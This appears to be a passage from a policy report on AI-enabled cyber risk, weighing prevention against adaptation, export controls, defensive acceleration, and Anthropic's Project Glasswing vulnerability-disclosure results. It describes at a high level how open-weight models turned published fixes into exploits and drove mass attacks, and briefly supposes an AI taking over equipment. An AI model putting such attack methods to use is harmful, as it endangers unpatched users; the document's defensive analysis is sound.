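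Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think chips are one. Both have a point. Training a leading model takes a very large number of scarce chips, which officials can try to track, but some published models can run on a consumer computer.

The two computer scientists acknowledge a weakness in their own alternative. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and utilities to improve their defences, and they think the US government is bad at organising this sort of work. Giving an order to a few AI companies is much easier. But if the government cannot organise the defences, any time gained through prevention will be wasted.

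### Calculating the buffer

The length of the adaptation buffer is a subtraction:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

The buffer has two parts when the forecast comes early. The first runs from the forecast until a closed model demonstrates the capability, and the second is the lag until open-weight models match it. Suppose researchers clearly forecast a new cyber capability six months before the first demonstration, and open-weight models match it 4 to 7 months afterwards, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The buffer is then 10 to 13 months, compared with 4 to 7 months if the forecast comes only at the demonstration.

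| When the clear forecast comes | Buffer, with a lag of 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|
| 12 months before the first demonstration | 16 to 19 months |
| 6 months before | 10 to 13 months |
| At the demonstration | 4 to 7 months |
| 3 months after | 1 to 4 months |

Forecasts can come late if a company keeps its best model to itself or someone finds a dangerous new use for an old one. The buffer can be negative if people recognise the danger only after the capability has spread. Bostrom similarly argues that international agreements may take decades to negotiate, while the danger may become urgent much sooner.

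Ten months is ample time to put some defences in place. The maker of a web browser that updates itself can distribute a patch within weeks. Training a hospital's staff or rehearsing a recovery plan might take months. Replacing obsolete control software throughout an electricity network could take years, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that burnt-out transformers can also take years to replace.

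Suppose a defence takes 18 months to build. With a buffer of 10 to 13 months, society would be exposed for 5 to 8 months after attackers gained the capability. A further six-month delay would lengthen the buffer to 16 to 19 months and cut the exposure to two months at most. For a defence that takes ten years, the same delay would also cut exposure by six months, but more than eight years would remain. A defence that takes three weeks would be ready in time even without the further delay, but the delay would still postpone any attacks that got past it.

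These calculations assume that work begins on the day of the forecast. If officials take four months to agree on funding, a 10-month buffer allows only six months of work. The calculations also apply only to cyberattacks.

### What lengthens the buffer

Toner recommends lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying their wide availability. Earlier forecasts can come from uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. When OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in 2025, it reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a clear forecast and concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

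Forecasting gives defenders extra time while letting legitimate users use each model as soon as it appears. But that time comes before the first demonstration, when defenders do not have the new model to help them and may struggle to raise money to counter a threat that nobody has seen. A month gained through delay comes after the demonstration, so defenders can use it to test their own systems against the model.

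Developers can use that later period for staged release, giving a new model to selected defenders before the public, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. The defenders' head start lasts only until another company publishes an equally capable model, so the most cautious developer cannot set its length alone. Z.ai extended the head start by about two weeks when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3.

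Weight security prevents a theft from ending the buffer early, but does not slow down a company that trains its own model. Safeguards against distillation can slow such a company. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

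Controls on computing power could add further delay. Chinese companies have been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting access to data centres abroad. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this route (BIS, 2026; details in Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provided such a service have 90 days to get a licence.

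The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each rated at about 15,800. Toner's example of someone export controls cannot reach is a person with eight such processors in a basement, or about 1% of the threshold. The rule can therefore make it harder to train a large new model, but it cannot stop people from running one that a company has already published.

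People familiar with the companies' plans told reporters that the rule could substantially affect training. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The rule could also delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later.

Doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve would add about three months to the open-weight lag, rather than double it. If Moonshot becomes able to match a capability at a random moment between releases, users wait half an interval on average for the next release, so the wait would rise from three months to six. In the worked example, the buffer would grow from 10–13 months to about 13–16. This assumes that each new model is as capable as it would otherwise have been and that no other company publishes an equivalent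 first.

That last condition may not hold. The Business Times also reported that Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, four days after the rule took effect. The company says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models about three or four times its size. If so, better algorithms can make up for some of the missing chips. The predictions about delays come from anonymous sources who spoke a week after the rule took effect, so they are evidence of what the companies expect, not of what the rule has achieved.

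### Prevention in American law

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes what followed as a licensing system in practice, although the order did not require licences. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

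Critics of the order disagree about its main fault. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order created the structure for workable oversight but should have made it mandatory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

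Government access to a model 30 days before release can give defenders at most an extra month's warning. If nobody had forecast the capability, a buffer of 4 to 7 months would become 5 to 8, as long as the government passed the warning on. If researchers had clearly forecast it six months earlier, early access would not lengthen the buffer, though testing the model could still show defenders which weaknesses to fix first.

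The Commerce Department took a much more drastic step on 12 June, when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers worldwide until 1 July. The directive had the features that concern Kapoor and Narayanan, since officials acted before any demonstrated catastrophe, used executive power, and cut off ordinary customers along with potential attackers.

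Such a directive works only on a model that the developer still hosts. To control an open-weight model, the law would have to prevent its publication. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models. It is also unsettled whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. The November rule removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The government thus dropped one of its formal tools for controlling weights while tightening control over chips.

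The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would intervene earlier still, at the development stage. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to a November report in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

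In Toner's terms, the bill mainly targets the frontier, where a few companies with enormous data centres are much easier to supervise than many small users. If it worked, it would prevent or delay some dangerous capabilities. It would do little about capabilities already present in published models, and an American law would not by itself stop a foreign company from developing new ones.

### Where the two camps agree

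The practical disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Toner says she is open to all three of the barriers that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, as long as nobody expects them to prevent misuse indefinitely. She also reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want much the same things she does: a delay of a year or two before open releases, better protection against theft, and time for defenders to adapt.

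Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time if done well. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim their barriers are perfect, and they expect location checks only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. Bostrom thinks even a few years in which only specialists can use a dangerous technology would be valuable, because governments could use that time to introduce more lasting protection.

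The remaining disagreement is about what to do if the buffer runs out before the defences are ready. Hendrycks and colleagues want a standing ban on releasing the weights of expert-level virology models, whatever the state of medicine. Toner's argument implies that this ban will weaken as training becomes cheaper. Even so, if adequate vaccines and disease surveillance are still years away, a ban that holds for only some of those years could save many lives.

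## Speeding up protective technology before dangerous technology

Delaying a dangerous capability helps most if the defences against it are ready when the delay ends. Differential technology development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Prevention contributes by slowing dangerous technology, and the remaining task is to speed up protective technology.

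### Origins of the idea

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces the practice of speeding up protective technology to the Mohists of ancient China, who taught cities under attack how to defend themselves in the hope of making aggressive war impractical. Nick Bostrom named the modern idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed neither rare materials nor large factories. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating weapons could kill everyone.

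Governments and researchers still have some power over how fast each technology develops, and therefore over the order in which they arrive. Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares bans to door locks, which are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. He also points to the Dutch company ASML, whose machines for making advanced chips might take rivals more than a decade to copy. Sandberg reviews many bans and finds that none was fully effective. They worked best when the technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could enforce the rules. Open-weight AI models meet none of these conditions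 once a developer has published them.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed Bostrom's proposal into an approach for governments, funders and companies. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology, illustrated here with examples from Sandberg, who is one of them:

- A safety technology modifies the risky technology. Permissive action links, the locks that the United States began putting on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, make unauthorised use harder.
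- A defensive technology reduces the risk without modifying the risky technology. Encryption that a quantum computer cannot break protects secrets while leaving the computer as it is.
- A substitute technology provides similar benefits with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

These categories only partly match the distinction between prevention and adaptation. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is a safety technology but counts as prevention. Defensive technologies are adaptations, and they matter most once a dangerous model is in circulation.

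### Forecasting the risk

The method is to forecast a risk, find a technology that reduces it, and change their relative timing. Quantum computing is one of Sandberg's clearest examples. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption. Cryptographers know this well in advance, so they can design replacements that would withstand it, and the US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to get these into use before such a computer exists.

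Few forecasts are this easy. Sandberg thinks forecasting works best when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. But Hiram Maxim wrongly predicted that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar, and military censors saw no reason to stop him publishing. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

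It can also be hard to agree on whether a technology is protective at all. Nielsen gives five examples.

| Technology | Why it might protect people | Why it might endanger them |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack | It deters a first strike | It can devastate another country |
| Missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | Its owner has less to fear from retaliation and may strike first |
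| Brain-computer interface | It might help people keep up with advanced AI | Companies or governments could use it to influence people |
| Vaccine | It prevents disease | One side could withhold it from the other |
| Geoengineering | It might limit the effects of climate change | It could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten food supplies |

Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, and he finds existing technologies such as flame-retardant building materials easy to classify. The long-run effects of new technologies are much harder to judge. For example, Bostrom's 2002 list recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people today would call developing it protective.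 He wants people with different views to reassess each project independently and regularly.

### Choosing a defence and bringing it forward

Finding a suitable defence is easier if it acts directly on the cause of the harm, if people can agree on whether it works, and if it improves on something that already exists. Sandberg takes these conditions from earlier research on technological fixes. Quantum-safe encryption does well on all three. General-purpose technologies do badly because nobody can reliably predict their many indirect effects.

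AI research meant to protect people can also contribute to more dangerous systems. Nielsen has argued that some AI safety work has plausibly sped up the development of superintelligence. Slowing dangerous research can also delay defences. A tool that repairs software flaws has to find them first, so slowing research on finding flaws may delay the tool too. Funders can reduce the spillover from defensive research by paying for the parts that are of little use to attackers, such as faster testing and installation of patches.

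Spending can make a technology arrive sooner. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, but they used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more useful precedent. The price of a solar module fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled, so ten doublings would cut it to about 11% of the original price. Early support paid for panels that were still too expensive to compete, and the experience of making them helped bring the price down.

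A protective project also needs less agreement than a ban does. If each of ten funders has an independent 20% chance of supporting a sound project, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The same calculation applies to ten laboratories that might each mistakenly develop something dangerous. Sandberg therefore sees an advantage in accelerating defences, because one willing funder may be enough, while restraint requires every laboratory to cooperate.

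Inventing a protective technology does not ensure that people will use it. The US military resented permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, and their introduction lagged for many years after they became mandatory. Officials may have deliberately set some of the codes to all zeros. Late adoption is still better than none, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that speeding up protective technology can be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely.

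### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, makes a political version of the argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thinks delaying technology in general is very harmful, but he does not trust the pursuit of profit to select the safest technologies. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, and it is recovering as a result. Solar panels improved because concern about climate change led engineers, companies and governments to work on them for decades.

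Buterin wants to accelerate technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this strategy d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, although the "d" also stands for decentralised and differential, and *d/acc* (2025) adds democratic. He applies the strategy to physical security, biology, computer security and the quality of public information.

He argues that defence and decentralisation are connected. Small groups can look after themselves where defence is easy, and he cites Switzerland as a model, but where attack is easy they need a protector, who may then become a permanent ruler. The central authority can also be the source of the danger. He writes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 was airborne, and that research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic.

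Buterin therefore prefers defences that people can inspect and run for themselves, including open-source vaccines, air filters and software with mathematically proved security properties. He contrasts them with compulsory surveillance tags like those Bostrom describes in his vulnerable-world paper. But voluntary defences leave gaps wherever people neglect them, and an attacker can look for those gaps.

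The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that building these defences might be feasible if powerful AI were fifty years away, but AI may match people in only three years and far surpass them three years later. Society would then also have to slow the dangerous technology. Buterin offers two responses.

Buterin suggests legal liability for the harm that AI causes. He would put much of it on users, because they decide what a system does, and some on developers and companies that offer AI as a service, because many users could not pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. A power company, for example, would then have a strong reason to install defences that it might otherwise ignore.

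This proposal directly addresses the adoption problem, but it would burden organisations that did not intend the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore demand a stronger justification for it. A small water company may also be unable to pay for either better security or the damages.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could quietly exempt a military data centre. This is in tension with his dislike of central control, because any one of the three bodies could stop all the machines. He regards both liability and the hardware limit as temporary measures, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years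 later.

Someone also has to pay for defences that benefit everyone. Nielsen thinks markets supply safety well when customers see the danger at once. Three of the de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed in their first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or falls on other people. A company that leaves its computers open to attackers may pay for only a small part of the resulting damage.

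In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes deep funding to support useful but obscure software that loses out when projects compete for publicity. Jurors compare how much two projects contributed to a third, which he considers easier than estimating how much a project is worth to humanity. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. AI models extend the jurors' answers to thousands of other comparisons, and the models that agree best with the jurors receive the most weight.

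### How more investment changes the balance

Bostrom described technologies as neutral for security, apart from the effect of who develops them, if they help attackers and defenders equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that even an equal increase in both sides' efforts can change who has the advantage. More investment first favours attackers and later defenders, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

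One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that the software's developers and users do not know about. Suppose a system has N flaws, and that each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. The attacker spends A units and the defender D. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

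The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results.

| Flaws found by each side | Share missed by the defender | Expected zero days for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
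| 10 | 0% | 0 |

At low levels of effort, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so an attacker benefits from finding more. As effort increases, the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws, leaving little to exploit even for an attacker who puts in more effort. If there are ten flaws, an attacker with twice the defender's effort expects five zero days when the defender finds five flaws, but none when the defender finds all ten.

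Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a weak point can block an attack there, and with enough investment, the defender can cover every weak point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap, and one gap is enough for the whole attack to succeed.

Missile defence probably fails the full-coverage condition, because interceptors can miss and get in one another's way. If each missile faces one interceptor with an 80% chance of stopping it, an average of two missiles get through in an attack of ten, and twenty in an attack of a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogen attacks to later research. A vaccine against one virus leaves others uncovered, whereas cleaning indoor air could help against many airborne diseases.

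The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the period and that the two sides find the same flaws no more often than chance would predict. Developers add flaws all the time, so in the long run defenders have to find them faster than developers create them. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender, who can then fix them. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated flaw discovery ambiguous for this reason.

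In the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, which is a more serious weakness. If a machine's owner never installs patches, the attacker can use every flaw in the first column of the table. More effort on both sides would then keep helping the attacker across the whole range from one flaw to ten. The same AI tool could therefore make an automatically updated browser safer while making an unpatched factory computer easier to attack.

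Past wars also do not directly reveal the present balance between offense and defense. One argument that the balance rarely changes relies on the lack of an obvious long-run trend in deaths from conflict. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that such deaths do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons make this reply persuasive, since a country may have almost no defence against them and still not be attacked because its enemies fear retaliation.

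### Giving defenders access first

Differential access means giving defenders a capable AI model before others, or giving them a stronger version. The goal is to increase the defender's effort while the attacker's stays the same. If defenders fix the flaws they find, the benefit is easy to calculate with the ten-flaw model.

Suppose a program has ten flaws. Attackers and defenders can each find three at random with their existing tools, and a new model would let them find five. Releasing the model to everyone raises the expected number of zero days, meaning flaws that attackers find and defenders miss, from 2.1 to 2.5. Giving it only to defenders lowers the number to 1.5. Once attackers get the model too, the number rises to 2.5, unless defenders have moved on to a better model that finds seven, in which case it stays at 1.5. Defenders therefore need a new head start with each generation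 of models until they can find almost all the flaws.

Each head start has to give defenders enough time to install the repairs. Open-weight models lag about 4 to 7 months behind the most capable models on cyber tasks, which is long enough for some software companies but not for a utility that updates its equipment once a year.

The developer also has to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was limited to selected organisations. Large companies are much easier to check and support than thousands of small hospitals, but the hospitals may have the weakest defences. Leaving the choice to one AI company also gives it the sort of power that Buterin wants to avoid. His principles would favour published criteria and several competing providers, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

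Identity checks cannot completely remove the danger, because the same request may come from someone repairing a system or someone attacking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this dual use, which makes it hard to restrict attackers without also hindering defenders. Differential access is most useful where defenders can act on the results quickly and attackers can't easily get an equivalent model elsewhere.

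### Tests for choosing a project

A funder should first ask which side would gain more from a project, whatever its label. In the ten-flaw model, a tool that raises both sides from three discoveries to five gives the attacker 0.4 more zero days on average, while one that raises both from five to nine leaves the attacker with 1.6 fewer. Nobody knows how many flaws a real system contains, so a funder who cannot tell which case applies has good reason to prefer work that helps defenders more directly, such as automatic repair.

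The next test is how soon the defence would be in use. Suppose a grant could cut the time needed to put it in place from three years to 18 months. If the adaptation buffer is 10 to 13 months, the defence would still arrive late, but the period of exposure would be 18 months shorter, so the project may be well worth funding. But if another project offers similar protection within a year, the funder should usually support that one first.

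Finally, the funder needs to know who must adopt the defence. A browser company can protect millions of people with one automatic update, but better screening of synthetic DNA orders requires nearly every supplier to take part, because an attacker will look for one that does not.

Installing a defence more widely can stop more attacks than improving it. Suppose a defence stops 90% of attacks where it is installed, but covers only 30% of targets. If attackers choose targets at random, it stops 27% of attacks overall. Improving its success rate to 99% would raise the overall figure to about 30%, while doubling coverage would raise it to 54%. All these figures would be lower if attackers sought out unprotected targets, which makes it even more important to pay for installation.

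## Hardening software against AI-assisted attacks

Giving defenders a head start was first tried on a large scale in software security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By the end of August, a model with some of the same abilities was free to download. Defenders found flaws far faster in those months, but it was much harder to speed up fixing them and installing the fixes.

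### One flaw from discovery to installation

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a free cryptography library, to protect their connections. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, and so run a fake banking site that looked genuine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report published on 22 May, describes how such a discovery turns into protection:

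1. Discovery. The model flags a possible flaw and may build an exploit to show that it is real.
2. Verification. A security specialist reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and checks whether a fix already exists.
3. Disclosure. The specialist sends a private report to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. By convention the details stay secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner.
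4. Repair. The maintainers write and test a patch. For serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, this took two weeks on average.
5. Release. The maintainers publish a new version of the software that contains the patch.
6. Installation. The owner of each device installs the new version.

The maintainers of wolfSSL have patched the certificate flaw. Manufacturers that built the library into their products still have to issue their own updates, and each device remains vulnerable until its owner installs the update.

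Releasing a software fix can itself take weeks. Across 18 Firefox patches that Anthropic examined, the median time between the fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and the release of the updated browser was 19 days. Attackers can read that code before the update is released. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 study in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published but unreleased Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which should cut most of the wait, but only for people who install them.

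### Why repair backlogs grow

Suppose that AI tools flag 500 possible flaws a month, reviewers can confirm 200 of them, and maintainers can fix 50. Users then get at most 50 fixes a month. A better model that flags 5,000 would not change this, and neither would more reviewers. The number of known flaws waiting for a fix follows a simple rule:

backlog next month = backlog this month + flaws confirmed − flaws fixed

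In this example the backlog grows by 150 flaws a month, or by 350 if the number of reviewers doubles. The flaws were there before anyone confirmed them, so the software has not become worse. But more people now know about them, and an attacker with a similar model may find the same ones.

Anthropic's work on open-source software is an example of the rule. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the company's published totals for 22 May, and the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) gives the totals for 2 November.

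| | 22 May | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +3,491 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +532 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +2,959 |

The share of reports with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, while the backlog tripled. Maintainers were patching a little under 100 flaws a month. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports.

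The true backlog could be smaller. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those will be false alarms. If all of them were, about 1,200 real flaws would still lack a patch. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. The backlog could also be larger, because outside specialists have confirmed about 4,100 more findings than they have reported. Some of these are duplicates or known bugs, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because nobody has had time to report them.

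### Project Glasswing's first months

Project Glasswing, the early-access scheme for Mythos Preview, began on 7 April 2026. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, it started with twelve major technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for its models.

After a month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

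Open-source software fared much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated serious. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

The company gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90-day window, it did not know about some patches, and maintainers had too much to do. Several maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The 90-day window cannot explain much of the later backlog. Even if all 629 patches counted in November had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, more than 900 of those early reports would still have had no patch after five months, minus any that Anthropic has since removed as duplicates.

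Businesses repairing their own code moved much faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. A company that finds a flaw in its own program can assign an engineer to fix it that day, while a volunteer maintainer has to understand a stranger's report, design a fix and coordinate its release. The head start seems to have worked best where one organisation controlled most of the steps, as Mozilla does by writing, repairing and distributing its own browser.

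It is unclear how much of this depended on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds strong evidence that the model was a major advance in building exploits, but weaker evidence that it was much better at finding flaws. The jump in discoveries may be partly due to the money spent looking for them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The model's clearer advantage over earlier ones was in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which matters when reviewers' time is scarce.

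### What the November ledger counts

Critics soon questioned the results. In June, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The most detailed criticism comes from the security company VulnCheck, whose *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the November figures list 37,966 findings but Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 as fixed, which it calls "a staggering failure". Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since 8 September, while the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000.

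Maintainers have patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. This is a fairer repair rate than the 0.6% that comes from dividing 217 by 37,966. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 37,966 as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced before anyone checked it. Maintainers could not have fixed most of these because nobody had told them. The 217 counts only fixes marked in the ledger, which omits a flaw's details until its disclosure window closes, so the dashboard's total of 629 patches is more complete.

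The ledger had also lagged in June, when VulnCheck found 27 fixes in it while Anthropic was reporting 88 published advisories. VulnCheck has since traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed, which also suggests that the ledger is incomplete.

Some of the criticism still holds after these corrections. Anthropic says that reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked as real bugs, but this rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, so it does not measure how many findings are new or worth a maintainer's time. In October Anthropic launched a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to the projects. Of 34 published reports to curl, the maintainers rejected 19, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Other projects would probably accept a larger share, because curl is among the most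 thoroughly checked programs in the world.

The ledger also covers only open-source projects, so it omits what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed the ledger's total. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Schneier reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 570 flaws in July, about 620 in August and about 972 in September. The increases can't all be credited to Glasswing, since OpenAI runs a similar programme and many companies use models that anyone can buy. But they do show that large software makers sped up repairs along with discovery.

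VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. The Next Web reports that, in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. This is good evidence that the flaws AI finds are not unusually dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the work was unnecessary, because a flaw fixed before attackers learn of it also counts as unexploited.

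### When the head start ended

The release of GLM-5.3's weights at least partly ended the head start, a little under five months after Glasswing began. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

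An attacker does not need the best model if the target is weak enough. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack on August 31 in which one operator directed a few hundred AI agents at print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and exploited two flaws that had been public for four days. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims, about half of them schools, in 48 countries. Ezra and Zhang write for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with an interest in the market for new security products, but the victim count comes from GreyNoise.

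The length of the head start is therefore a poor measure of how well it protected people. Mozilla could find hundreds of flaws and release fixes for them well within five months, but a school that had not dealt with a four-day-old flaw would have gained nothing from a head start of five months or even ten.

### The PHP emergency and the attacks of autumn 2026

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, tested patching speed in October 2026. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). News of the flaws leaked before the maintainers were ready, and they released emergency fixes on 21 October.

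Ezra and Zhang report that attackers tried to exploit the flaws on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix, and that successful break-ins followed within three days. If those three days began with the first attempts, website operators had at most about two and a half days between the fix and the first successful break-ins. An organisation that allows a week to install urgent patches would have been too late.

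Many operators took other precautions besides patching. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. They lost visitors, but attackers had less to reach. According to SC Media UK, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys by 26 October, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

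Fast patching and restricted access probably deserve some of the credit, though it is hard to say how much. Attackers may also have struggled to make the exploit work on varied real systems, and some break-ins could have gone unnoticed. The episode shows that a large, loosely organised group of maintainers and operators can act within days when a threat has their full attention. They could not respond this way to each of the 972 flaws in a single Microsoft update, but one installation covers them all.

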